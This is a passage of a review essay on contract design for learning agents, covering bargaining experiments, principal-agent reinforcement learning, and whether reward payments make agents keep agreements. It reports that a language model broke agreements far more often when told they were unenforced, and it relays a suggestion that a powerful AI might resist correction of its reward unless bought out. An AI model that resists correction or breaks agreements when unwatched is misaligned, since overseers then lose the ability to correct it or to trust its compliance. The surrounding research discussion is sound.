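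Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested whether trained agents fail in this way. In their simplest game, two agents each choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. The utilitarian rule selects B, the egalitarian rule selects S, and a fair coin toss between the two maximises the Nash product. Neither agent gains by betraying the other, so any failure comes from disagreement about which outcome to choose.

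The researchers trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs. The agents still cooperated with their new partners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, but often did not in the repeated B-or-S game. One of the algorithms, LOLA, adjusts an agent's policy while anticipating how the other agent will learn, and it takes no principle of fairness as an input. Separate LOLA runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from those runs failed to coordinate when matched. So agents can learn incompatible ways of dividing the gain even when they are not given a principle of fairness.

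The second algorithm trains a cooperative policy for a chosen welfare function and punishes departures from it. Stastny and colleagues used it in a grid game in which the agents can collect shared coins together, but one agent benefits more from them. The other can collect some coins alone to make up for this. On a scale where 0 means failed cooperation and 1 is the best possible result under one of the welfare functions, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. When the first agent was utilitarian and the second inequality-averse, the score was 0.12.

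With the two agents' principles swapped, the score was 0.92, probably because each agent's principle now favoured the other. An agent that benefits more from the shared coins and dislikes inequality will let its partner take extra coins, and a utilitarian partner won't ask for them. In the pairing that failed, the worse-off agent presumably took extra coins and the other punished it for defecting. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing behaviour that served a different but impartial principle.

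They then gave some agents both principles and let them switch when the other agent seemed to follow a different one. This raised the score of the bad pairing to 0.69 if only the inequality-averse agent could switch, and to 0.91 if only the utilitarian agent could. But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because they end up following whichever principle a stubborn partner insists on. In the example with the cap, a cleaner willing to accept either 4.56 or 5 will get 4.56 from an eater that won't go higher.

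These agents could not write down a number and propose it to each other. A contract would make it clear that they disagree over whether the number should be 4.56 or 5, so neither would mistake the disagreement for cheating, but it would not give either agent a reason to concede.

### Caution and private information

Schmid and colleagues studied how learning agents divide a gain when their attitudes to risk differ. Two agents moved around a grid, claiming each cell they stepped on, and each agent's share of the prize was the share of cells it claimed. If either stepped on a cell the other had claimed, bargaining failed and both got −1. The researchers made some agents cautious by having them judge actions by their worst outcomes instead of the average. After 120,000 episodes, an agent got a smaller share the more cautious it was, and a larger share the more cautious its opponent was.

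Nash's rule makes the same prediction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example where one agent values its share x of a prize at x, and a risk-averse agent values its share y at √y. The rule gives the first agent two thirds of the prize. If the cleaner valued its gain at the square root, the payment would fall from 6.5 to 5.33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the risk-averse agent about 38% of the prize instead of 33%.

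So far the eater has known that cleaning costs 3. Now suppose that the cost is equally likely to be 3 or 8, and that only the cleaner knows which. If the eater makes a final offer of 3, the cleaner accepts half the time, and the eater gains 3.5 on average. If the eater offers 8, the cleaner always accepts, but the eater gains only 2. The eater therefore offers 3, and when the cost is 8 nobody cleans, although cleaning would have produced a gain of 2. The proposer still takes as much as it can, but this no longer maximises welfare.

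*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this as a general trade-off between demanding more and risking a refusal. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), who proved that efficient trade cannot be guaranteed when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation. Counter-offers and better training therefore may not solve the problem.

In a second experiment, Schmid and colleagues had a seller and a buyer set prices for an item of high or low quality, which only the seller could see. There was always some price at which a sale benefited both. A low-quality item was worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a high-quality one 0.4 and 0.6. Trades failed more often when the two qualities were about equally common, and more often still when the buyer valued high quality less. With an even mix and the values above, an average item is worth 0.45 to the buyer, so a price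 between 0.4 and 0.45 would in principle have allowed every sale, but the agents had to find that narrow range by trial and error.

### Counter-offers by learning agents

Few experiments let reinforcement learners make counter-offers over the terms of a contract. The closest is *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), which trained language models to sell under contracts with 7 to 10 open terms. The seller and buyer took turns to accept or make a counter-offer, for up to 12 rounds, and neither knew how much the other cared about each term.

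Under the same training settings, the smallest seller (2.3 billion parameters) did not improve measurably, while the largest (31 billion) improved by 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1. With a higher learning rate, the largest seller learned to open with a specific proposal in 99.7% of negotiations, compared with at most 26% for untrained sellers. It also learned to ask for a lot and then concede. Its opening proposals would have scored 0.757 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, and the final deals scored 0.135 less. But the buyer was a fixed model, and the contract was scored when the parties agreed, with no later game in which they acted under it.

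Other recent work has two learners but simpler terms. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), two basic reinforcement learners take turns proposing one of two options with fixed payoffs. Even when they agreed often, one of them could sometimes still gain by deviating in situations that rarely came up, so their strategies were not necessarily credible. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which a learning algorithm settles on an unequal division in a bargaining game with a limited number of rounds. Learning agents therefore may not arrive at Rubinstein's division, even if they reach a deal almost every time. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained language model negotiates with several buyers at once, but only over a price, not over anyone's later behaviour.

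*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) connects agreements to later play, but without counter-offers. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, and the proposals bind only if all the agents then commit to them. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. MOCA ended in mutual defection in the same experiment, although it had succeeded earlier with the fine that Christoffersen and colleagues designed. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure to the lack of a hand-crafted contract space.

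Zhu and colleagues also show that agents can divide a gain without payments. In one repeated game, an agent gets 2 by exploiting the other, which loses 1, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. No agreement about a single step can benefit both. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns exploiting each other, and each averaged 0.5 per step.

Nobody appears to have trained two agents to bargain over a contract parameter and then play a Markov game under the value they agree on. Trying this with MOCA would take fairly little compute, because its agents could use their value estimates to practise thousands of rounds of offers and counter-offers without playing the game.

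## Contracts written by a principal who cannot see what agents do

In the bargaining example, the eater paid for each cleaning. Suppose the eater can see the river but not the cleaner. Rain sometimes washes the waste away, and new waste sometimes covers a stretch that the cleaner has just cleared. The eater can base payment only on whether the river is clean, so the cleaner may be paid by luck or go unpaid despite working.

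Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants work done and writes the payment terms, while the agent does the work and bears its cost. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent takes a hidden action. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on chance, so the contract lists one payment per outcome. Under limited liability, no payment is negative, so the agent never owes the principal anything. An action is incentive compatible under a contract if no other action gives the agent a higher expected payment after costs. The agent can also refuse the work, which the model represents as an action that costs nothing. Under limited liability, this action guarantees the agent an expected payment after costs of at least 0.

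### The least payment that makes effort worthwhile

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions and two outcomes. Success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and failure is worth nothing.

| | Chance of success | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Idle** | 0.1 | 0 |

Let the principal pay b for success. It pays nothing for failure, since that would only make idling more attractive. The agent expects 0.9b − 0.8 if it works and 0.1b if it idles, so working is at least as good when

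0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so b ≥ 1

At a payment of 1, the agent expects 0.1 whether it works or idles, and the usual assumption is that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The principal then expects 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5. With no contract, the agent would idle and the principal would expect about 0.16.

A principal that could see the agent working would pay it 0.8 to work and keep 0.6. Because this principal can't, it has to leave the agent a surplus of 0.1. Limited liability prevents it from recovering that surplus by paying 0.9 for success and charging 0.1 for failure, a contract that would leave the agent with 0 whether it worked or idled. Limited liability also rules out an entry fee of 0.1, the kind of signing payment that peers can make in the augmented game.

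This restriction can lower welfare. Suppose success is worth only 1.1 to the principal. If the agent works, the two together get 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, compared with 0.11 if it idles. But the principal still has to pay 1 for success, which leaves it with 0.09. It gets 0.11 by offering nothing, so it lets the agent idle. If the principal could charge an entry fee of 0.1, it would get 0.19 from having the agent work and would choose that efficient outcome.

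When there are more actions, the principal can use a linear program to find the cheapest contract that induces each one, then pick the action that leaves it the most after payment. Dütting and colleagues point out that the resulting contracts can be strange, sometimes paying less for a better outcome, and are sensitive to small errors. In the example, if the principal offers 0.99 instead of 1, the agent stays idle and the principal's return drops from 0.5 to about 0.06. A principal that learns by trial and error can therefore lose most of its return by offering slightly less than the best contract.

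Many researchers instead use linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. When there are only two outcomes and one is worth nothing, the principal loses nothing by this, since a share of 9/14 is the same contract as a payment of 1. In a larger example with three actions and three outcomes, Dütting and colleagues find that the best linear contract gives the principal 3 and the best contract of any kind gives 3.5. The ratio between the two can be as large as the number of actions. But a single share is easy to learn. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes with a language-model agent whose training had finished, and settled close to the theoretical best.

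### A new contract at every step

Ivanov and colleagues extend the model to tasks with many steps. At each step, the principal observes the state and offers a contract. The agent sees the offer and chooses a hidden action. The action leads to a random outcome, which determines the payment and the next state. In the augmented game of Christoffersen and colleagues, by contrast, agents negotiate once and the contract lasts until the end.

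When a task has several steps, the principal can try to make empty threats. Suppose the work-or-idle task happens twice. If the principal pays 1 for success each time, it expects 1 in total and the agent expects 0.2. The principal could instead announce that, if the first attempt fails, it will offer nothing for the second. The agent would then risk losing a second round worth 0.1, so it will work in the first for a payment of only 0.9. Ivanov and colleagues put the principal's total under this threat at 1.04. (It should be nearer 1.06, because even an idle agent succeeds one time in ten.) But once the first attempt has failed, the principal would get 0.5 by paying as usual and only 0.16 by carrying out the threat. Carrying it out would also punish an agent that worked and was unlucky, or that was still exploring. The researchers therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes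 such threats.

Their algorithm alternates between the two parties:

1. Hold the principal's contracts fixed, and find the agent's best action in every state under every contract it might be offered there.
2. Hold the agent's responses fixed, and find the principal's best contract in every state.

The first round finds the right contracts for the last step, because no later steps affect them. The next round can then find the right contracts for the step before it, and so on back to the start. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds for a game with horizon T. In games without a last step, the procedure may never converge.

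The proof assumes each round finds exact solutions. In large games, neural networks have to estimate the values, which makes the cliff a danger. The researchers tested this on randomly generated projects, each a tree of decisions with 1,023 states. They paired the trained principal with an agent that always responded optimally. The principal came within about 2% of its best possible return, although it encouraged the right action in only about 90% of states. Presumably most of the mistakes were in states that the agent rarely reached or where the choice mattered little.

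A principal can also partly protect itself against errors in its estimates by paying slightly more than they call for. Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging. In the one-step example, a payment of 1.05 costs the principal an extra 0.045 on average, and the agent will still work if its true cost is as high as 0.84.

### A principal in a social dilemma

In their experiments with several agents, Ivanov and colleagues no longer hide the agents' actions from the principal, so it can base payments on what each agent does. Its aim also changes to maximising the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. The payments come from outside the group, so they don't sum to zero.

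The researchers illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the principal pays each agent 1 when both cooperate, joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but joint defection remains one too. If it also promises 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. The principal then pays 2 in total every time both agents cooperate. The agents could get the same result for nothing by agreeing on a fine of slightly more than 2 for defecting, which neither would have to pay. A principal under limited liability can't impose fines, so it has to keep paying for cooperation.

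The main experiment used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The group does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone, but agents that train separately do not learn to do this. The principal recommended an action to each agent at every step and paid those that complied.

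In training, the principal found behaviour that matched the best achievable welfare, with payments to the agents of just over 30% of that welfare. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch under the principal's payment scheme. Welfare and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the new agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of states.

The method was less reliable in a smaller version, with a 3-by-3 grid and 20 steps. The new agents fell short of the best welfare, and they found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the recommendations. This was probably because the principal's training made the simplifying assumption that each agent would either always follow the recommendations or always ignore them. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare fixed the problem.

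For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues tried a simpler scheme that paid each agent a constant fraction of the other's reward. With the same total budget, it produced much lower welfare. They describe this scheme as an adaptation of the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, but it leaves out the hand-written condition that made those contracts effective. In the Coin Game, a designer could fine agents for taking a coin of the wrong colour, and a fairly small fine would probably be enough because such a coin is worth only 0.2. The experiment shows that a principal can learn when to pay without being told which events matter, but it doesn't show that this works better than a good fixed form of contract.

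### Hidden actions in a team

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* considers hidden actions with several agents. In its introductory example, a father asks two children to put up a Christmas tree while he is out. If both help, the tree goes up properly. If only one helps, it is equally likely to go up properly or to burn down. If neither helps, there is no tree. The father sees the result but not who helped.

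Suppose helping costs each child 1. Each child's help raises the chance of a good tree by 0.5, whether or not the other child helps. The father can therefore get both to help by promising each slightly more than 2 for a good tree. He pays about 4 in total for work that costs the children 2.

He can do this without identifying a shirker because he pays both children or neither. The earlier contract that depended only on the number of defectors failed because its payments had to sum to zero, which isn't required when a principal has its own money to pay the agents.

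Contract designers usually predict behaviour with a Nash equilibrium, in which agents choose independently. Learning agents may instead reach a less restrictive kind of equilibrium, because they all adapt to the same history of play and their choices can become correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, a joint action is drawn from a probability distribution, and each agent receives its own part as a recommendation. No agent gains by departing from its recommendation if the others follow theirs, as with drivers obeying a traffic light. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent would gain by committing to one fixed action before it hears its recommendation. Under several common kinds of learning, the agents' average play over time approaches equilibria of this coarse type.

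A contract that works in a Nash equilibrium might therefore fail with learning agents. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in one-shot games where the principal gives each agent a share of the total reward. Its strongest result is for rewards with diminishing returns, where a contribution adds less the more others have already done. Given any contract and a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, its method computes a modified contract that guarantees the principal a constant fraction of its original return in every coarse correlated equilibrium, regardless of the number of agents.

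They also show that, with diminishing returns and in a somewhat broader class of games, deliberately inducing correlated behaviour can increase the principal's payoff by at most a constant factor. One step of the proof shows that if the principal doubles every agent's share, some Nash equilibrium produces at least half the reward of the original correlated behaviour. For example, if the shares totalled 20% of an expected reward of 100, the principal kept 80. After doubling, the shares total 40%, so in that equilibrium the principal keeps at least 60% of 50, which is 30.

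These guarantees depend on how the agents' contributions combine. In the broader class, the worst Nash equilibrium under a contract can be much worse than the best. For arbitrary rewards, the best randomised equilibrium can be better than the best non-randomised one by any factor, even with four agents that each decide whether to act. Cleanup would be a hard case because the first few cleanings are worth much more together than separately. No apples grow until agents have removed enough waste.

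Contracts that make an action strictly dominant avoid the problem. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5, joint cooperation is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, because an agent that ever defected would gain by committing to cooperate.

### Principals that learn what to offer

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* uses correlated and coarse correlated equilibria to design contracts automatically. A pretrained neural network predicts the equilibrium that two agents will reach in any game where each has up to 16 actions. A second network outputs payments. Because the predictor is differentiable, the method can calculate how a small change in each payment would alter the agents' behaviour and adjust the second network to raise the principal's return.

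On randomly generated problems with correlated equilibria, the contracts raised the principal's return by a predicted average of 0.25, but an exact solver put the gain at only 0.05. By the solver's calculations, 48% of the contracts left the principal worse off than offering nothing. With coarse correlated equilibria, the gap was smaller, with a predicted gain of 0.33 and an exact gain of 0.20. The second network had probably learned to exploit the predictor's errors. A similar problem occurred in the small Coin Game, where the principal had also trained on a simplified model of how agents respond.

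In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, the principal offers two agents of different ability the same share of the reward they collect. It cannot see their abilities. The principal has to learn more slowly than the agents. If it responded at once to agents that had not yet learned to refuse bad offers, it would cut their share to zero.

When the principal maximised only its own return, total wealth in the Coin Game (including the principal's) still fell to 3.4, compared with 45.5 under a fixed share of two thirds. The researchers then penalised the principal for differences in wealth among all three parties. At the best setting, learning produced the same total as the fixed share, 45.5, but left the poorest party with 14.7 instead of 11.2.

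In a more complex game of gathering, trading and building, the penalised principal reached a total of 306.4, compared with 180.7 under the fixed share. This result is less reliable because it varied widely between training runs and because a penalty ten times as strong reduced the total to 152.3.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* tests its search method on a version of Cleanup that starts with five harvesters. The principal can recruit up to five cleaners and fund them with a tax on the harvesters' rewards. The search tried only 20 designs in each run. The best design had five cleaners and a 4% tax, and gave each harvester a return of 49.96, compared with 30.27 without recruits. Each cleaner got 0.28, barely above the 0 it needed to accept, much as a cleaner does when the eater makes it a final offer. Because the comparison is between ten agents with payments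 and five without, it doesn't show how much the tax would achieve in a group of fixed size.

Other work assumes the principal knows less. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the principal first estimates which payments will change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, average welfare approaches the best possible level, but the principal has to observe the agent's actions. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) covers a principal and an agent with different beliefs about how the environment works. An agent that thinks success is unlikely will want a larger payment for succeeding, so the principal has to infer the agent's beliefs before setting the terms.

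### How this differs from a contract among peers

| | Peers in the augmented game | Principal with hidden actions | Principal in the Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the terms** | One of the agents | The principal | The principal |
| **What the terms maximise** | The proposer's return | The principal's return | The agents' total reward, at low cost |
| **What payments depend on** | States and everyone's actions | Outcomes | States and everyone's actions |
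| **Who pays** | The other agents | The principal | The principal |
| **Can an agent lose reward through a payment?** | Yes | No | No |

Unlike a peer that can use signing payments, a principal under limited liability cannot always collect the whole gain from cooperation, so it sometimes prefers an outcome with a smaller total gain, as in the example where success was worth 1.1. The benevolent principal in the Coin Game does not have this preference only because the researchers made welfare its goal.

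It also matters who funds the payments. If one designer trains all the agents, adding 30% to their rewards costs nothing, because the rewards are numbers in a training program. If the agents work for different companies and the payments are money, someone outside the group has to want cooperation enough to pay for it. A tax on the agents could replace the outside money, but agents that can refuse the tax will accept it only if they expect to gain more from cooperation than they pay.

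## Does changing the reward make an agent keep an agreement?

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* has no concept of "breaking" a contract, so it does not show that changing rewards is enough to secure an agreement. Later work has largely kept to changing rewards. For instance, Wyse and colleagues mention an extension to the game Minecraft, which they describe as still limited to reward augmentation.

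None of these papers sets out in full why reward augmentation should be enough. A reconstruction of the argument needs five premises:

1. Every payment that falls due goes through.
2. Each agent acts on its changed reward, both during training and afterwards.
3. Payments can depend on everything that matters.
4. Reward can move between agents without losing value.
5. The terms cover every situation that arises.

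If all five premises hold, an agent that has signed a well-designed contract will do its part, even if it places no value on keeping promises. In a simulation, the designer can program the payments to go through at full value, but outside a simulation any of the premises can fail.

### When payments fail

A training program makes a payment by subtracting from one agent's reward and adding to another's, so an agent cannot run out of reward, but agents that trade in money or resources can run out of them. In one version of the game that Wyse and colleagues use, agents promise to pay for each other's moves with coloured chips. When payment is due, an agent may refuse to hand over the chip or have none left.

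Wyse and colleagues also test contracts that transfer the chips automatically, so agents cannot refuse. If an agent has no chip to transfer, its score drops to zero. This penalty gives agents a strong reason to keep enough chips in reserve, but the other agent still does not get the chip it was counting on.

Enforcement does not have to be perfect, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting. If a fine f is imposed with probability q, a defector loses qf on average, so cooperating is still better when qf is above 1. A fine of 1.5 is enough if it is imposed more than two thirds of the time, and a fine of 50 is enough if it is imposed more than 2% of the time.

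A large fine works only on an agent that can pay it. If an agent owns 1.2, a fine of 50 takes only 1.2 from it, and the agent would have to be fined for more than 83% of its defections to be deterred. The agents could leave deposits when they sign, but they would need the money in advance and would have to trust whoever holds it.

### When training ends

A contract's payments shape an agent's policy during training, but afterwards the agent may run on a fixed policy that doesn't take the payments as input. An agent trained with MOCA, for example, takes the contract parameter θ as an input. If the payments stopped but θ still indicated a fine of 1.5, the agent would keep cooperating. It might also respond badly to a real payment in a situation unlike any in its training. Both cases follow from how a fixed policy works, though no experiment with MOCA seems to have tested either.

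A designer can avoid this by letting agents continue to learn, or by using agents that plan ahead with their current rewards. Such agents respond to the payments they expect, including when they expect the payments to stop.

### Two reasons to comply

An agent may keep an agreement because breaking it is unprofitable, or because it agreed. As long as enforcement works, the two kinds of agent can behave identically.

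Suppose that two agents agree to cooperate in 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fine of 1.5 for defecting. After 100 rounds, the system that collects the fines breaks down, and both agents know that nobody will repair it. An incentive-driven agent now gains 1 by defecting in each round. (With a known last round, the prospect of retaliation gives two such agents no reason to hold back.) A committed agent continues to cooperate because it said it would. Their rewards per round are:

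| Pair of agents | While fines work | After fines stop |
|---|---|---|
| Both committed | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Both incentive-driven | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| One incentive-driven, one committed | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |

An observer would not be able to tell from the first 100 rounds which pair was playing, so a test of whether agents keep agreements has to include situations where breaking the agreement brings more reward. The test should also allow for habit, since an agent with a fixed policy might continue to cooperate after the breakdown only because nobody had retrained it.

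Commitment can leave an agent worse off than having no agreement. In the mixed pair, the committed agent gets −3 per round instead of −2. It could protect itself by keeping the agreement only as long as the other agent does, and would then lose just one extra unit, in the first round after the breakdown.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, ran a small experiment on this difference with the language model Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave it a fixed agreement and varied only whether they told it that the agreement would be enforced. In one-shot games, it broke the agreement 4.0% of the time when told this and 27.3% of the time when not. In a fishing game where they told it to be selfish, the figures were 51.3% and 84.7%.

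Believing in enforcement clearly affected this model's behavior. It is less clear why the model still complied in 73% of the one-shot games without enforcement. Half of these games were Stag Hunts, where cooperating can be in an agent's own interest, so compliance there is weak evidence of commitment. The fishing agreement allowed each agent 3 tons of fish a month from a lake that could sustain 10, so an agent could break it without harming the stock.

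### What payments cannot depend on

A contract can punish deviations only if they leave some trace, as in the detectability condition of Christoffersen and colleagues. Often only some of the work leaves a trace. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses a result from economics that paying for the part that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because test scores reward drilling for the test over harder things such as creative problem-solving.

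The same could happen in a game like Cleanup. Suppose an agent has ten steps to spend at the river. A step spent removing waste is worth 2 apples to the group, and a step spent unblocking a drain is worth 3, but only waste removal leaves a record. If the others pay the agent a flat amount for being at the river, it has no reason to prefer either job. If it then divides its time equally, the group gains 25 apples. If the others instead pay it for each piece of waste it removes, it spends all ten steps removing waste, and the group gains only 20.

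One reply is to use richer contracts. Haupt and colleagues show that these can raise welfare even when agents see only part of the state, but a wider choice of contracts does not create a record of who unblocked the drain.

Rewarding agents for eventual results, such as the number of apples the group picks, may help more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an extreme version, in which a principal sells the whole firm to the agent. The agent then collects all the returns, so it has a reason to do all of the work well, including the parts nobody measures. Agents in a group cannot each own everything, but they can share their rewards. However, as Hughes and colleagues pointed out about group rewards, an idle agent also collects its share.

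### Moving reward without losing value

The welfare theorem assumes that agents can transfer reward without loss and that a unit of reward is worth the same to each of them. In Emergency Merge, the ambulance can therefore compensate the cars out of its own reward. A real ambulance cannot give other drivers time, so it would have to compensate them with something both sides value, such as money.

The units of reward also matter. If one company multiplies all its agent's rewards by 100, the agent behaves as before in the original game, but its interests count 100 times as much in the sum that the theorem maximises. If the agents belong to different owners, their rewards need a common unit for "welfare" to be meaningful.

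Small losses in transfer do less damage. In the earlier example, cleaning the river lowers the cleaner's reward by 3 and raises the eater's by 10. If a fifth of every payment disappears in fees, the eater has to pay at least 3.75 for the cleaner to receive 3. Their total gain falls from 7 to between 5 and 6.25, depending on the price. A deal remains possible unless more than 70% of the payment disappears. If nobody pays a fine in equilibrium, no reward is lost. The fine of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still produce cooperation if the whole amount vanished instead of going to the other agent.

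Limits on the size of payments can matter more. In one type of contract, Wyse and colleagues let agents promise each other part of their final scores, up to the 20 points they get for reaching a goal. This cap keeps scores from falling below zero, but it also rules out agreements that need a larger payment.

### Situations that the terms leave out

Economists call an enforceable agreement a complete contingent contract if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The contracts in the welfare theorem are complete. Fixed-form contracts are usually incomplete, because they attach a payment to only one kind of event.

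Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why people write incomplete contracts. People cannot foresee everything, and some contingencies are not worth the cost of drafting a clause. A court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap to fill later, when they know more, or one of them keeps quiet about a gap because mentioning it would reveal private information. Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

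They mainly argue that designers of reward functions face the same problems, so errors in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also treats complete contracts as infeasible for AI systems, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance.

**Renegotiation.** Agents can replace a contract that turns out badly, but the old terms affect the price of doing so. Suppose the eater has agreed to pay 6.5 for a cleaning. Then rain washes most of the waste away, so cleaning is worth only 2 to the eater but still costs the cleaner 3. Cleaning would now produce a net loss of 1, but under the contract the cleaner would gain 3.5 and the eater would lose 4.5. The eater can persuade the cleaner not to clean by paying it between 3.5 and 4.5. This avoids the net loss, but the eater pays without getting any cleaning.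 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may similarly have to "buy out" a powerful AI system that would otherwise resist a correction to its reward.

Contracts between people also contain implied terms, which nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of moving boxes across a room. A robot that gets a reward for each box will knock over a vase in its way. A human worker paid per box walks around the vase, because she expects that if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to her contract.

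They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human values will need to draw on norms from outside the designed reward. They do not think a designer could solve the problem by listing the norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, the worker should probably not worry about the vase. An AI system would have to predict, as the worker does, which actions people would condemn. The paper has no experiment showing that this can work, and an agent that learns only from a contract's payments has no incentive to make such predictions.

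### When the terms cannot tell situations apart

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about incomplete contracts. In their model, a contract's language sorts the states of the world into groups, and the terms must be the same for all states in a group. They call a group incontractible if no single joint action maximises welfare in all its states. For example, it might be best for an agent to clean the river on dry days and pick apples on rainy days, when the rain cleans the river. If the contract's terms cannot depend on the weather, dry and rainy days form an incontractible group.

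This alone does not have to reduce welfare. If a contract pays 1.5 for cleaning in any weather, and cleaning costs the agent 1 on dry days and 2 on rainy days, an agent that knows whether it is raining will clean only on dry days.

The theorem therefore relies on a much stronger assumption, which Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility. Whatever contract the designer chooses, there must be some states, with a positive total probability, in which no welfare-maximising joint action is a Nash equilibrium. Write W*(ω) for the highest possible welfare in state ω, and W(M, ω) for the welfare of the best equilibrium under contract M. The theorem then says that the expected gap is positive for every contract:

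E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)] > 0

The result follows almost directly from the assumption. In the problem states, even the best equilibrium falls short of the maximum, and in other states it cannot exceed the maximum, so it falls short on average. The average gap is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any joint action that isn't optimal. If that probability is 0.1 and that loss is 2, every contract loses at least 0.2 on average.

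What matters, then, is when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that it does in two cases, both for games in which defecting is always tempting:

- An agent can defect without changing anything that the contract can verify. It receives the same payment either way, so the temptation remains.
- Payments are too small to outweigh the temptation, as with a fine of 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

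They acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts are complete, or if payments of any size can depend on the right outcome. They also discuss an objection from Maskin and Tirole (1999), who argued that parties who cannot describe future situations can sometimes do just as well by writing their contract in terms of payoffs. That argument requires, among other things, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and other economists have disputed whether they can.

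### Hidden effort in two games

Huang and colleagues tested five language models on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The models read each game as a story with the payoffs listed. In one story, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against misuse. In the harder version, each agent also chose between high and low effort, and the contract could not mention effort.

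The agents negotiated for up to five turns. When contracts were enforced, another model then translated the agreement into code that could fine an agent, transfer reward or replace an agent's chosen action. The code most often replaced actions, so many of these contracts were action contracts, not transfer contracts.

When effort was hidden, agents instructed to be selfish reached the best joint outcome in about 40% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 32% of Stag Hunts, even though their contracts were enforced. They still took the cooperative action 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% of the time in the Stag Hunt, so most of the shortfall came from low effort, which the contracts could not cover. Without hidden effort, the agents fell 16 percentage points short of always reaching the best outcome in both games, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.36).

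These percentages count games that missed the best outcome, and say little about how much welfare the agents lost. The payoff formula that Huang and colleagues give allows the following rewards, for example, once a contract has made both agents cooperate:

| | Agent 2: high effort | Agent 2: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Agent 1: low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

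An agent does better with low effort if the other works hard, and with high effort if the other does not. In both of the game's equilibria without randomisation, one agent therefore works hard and the other slacks. Welfare is then 19 out of a possible 20, but this counts as a failure under the measure. Actual losses were larger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and in the Stag Hunt, where they earned 87%.

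A different contract, which splits the agents' total reward equally, could solve this game. Each agent would get 10 when both work hard, 9.5 when only one does and 6 when neither does, so working hard is always better. This contract requires a record of the rewards but not of effort. The agents in the experiment could not use it because the code could access their visible actions but not their final rewards.

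Huang and colleagues also tested prosocial agents, which they instructed to maximise the group's total, and agents with no instruction about whose reward to pursue. Averaged over the five models, the percentages of hidden-effort games that reached the best outcome were:

| Game and contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
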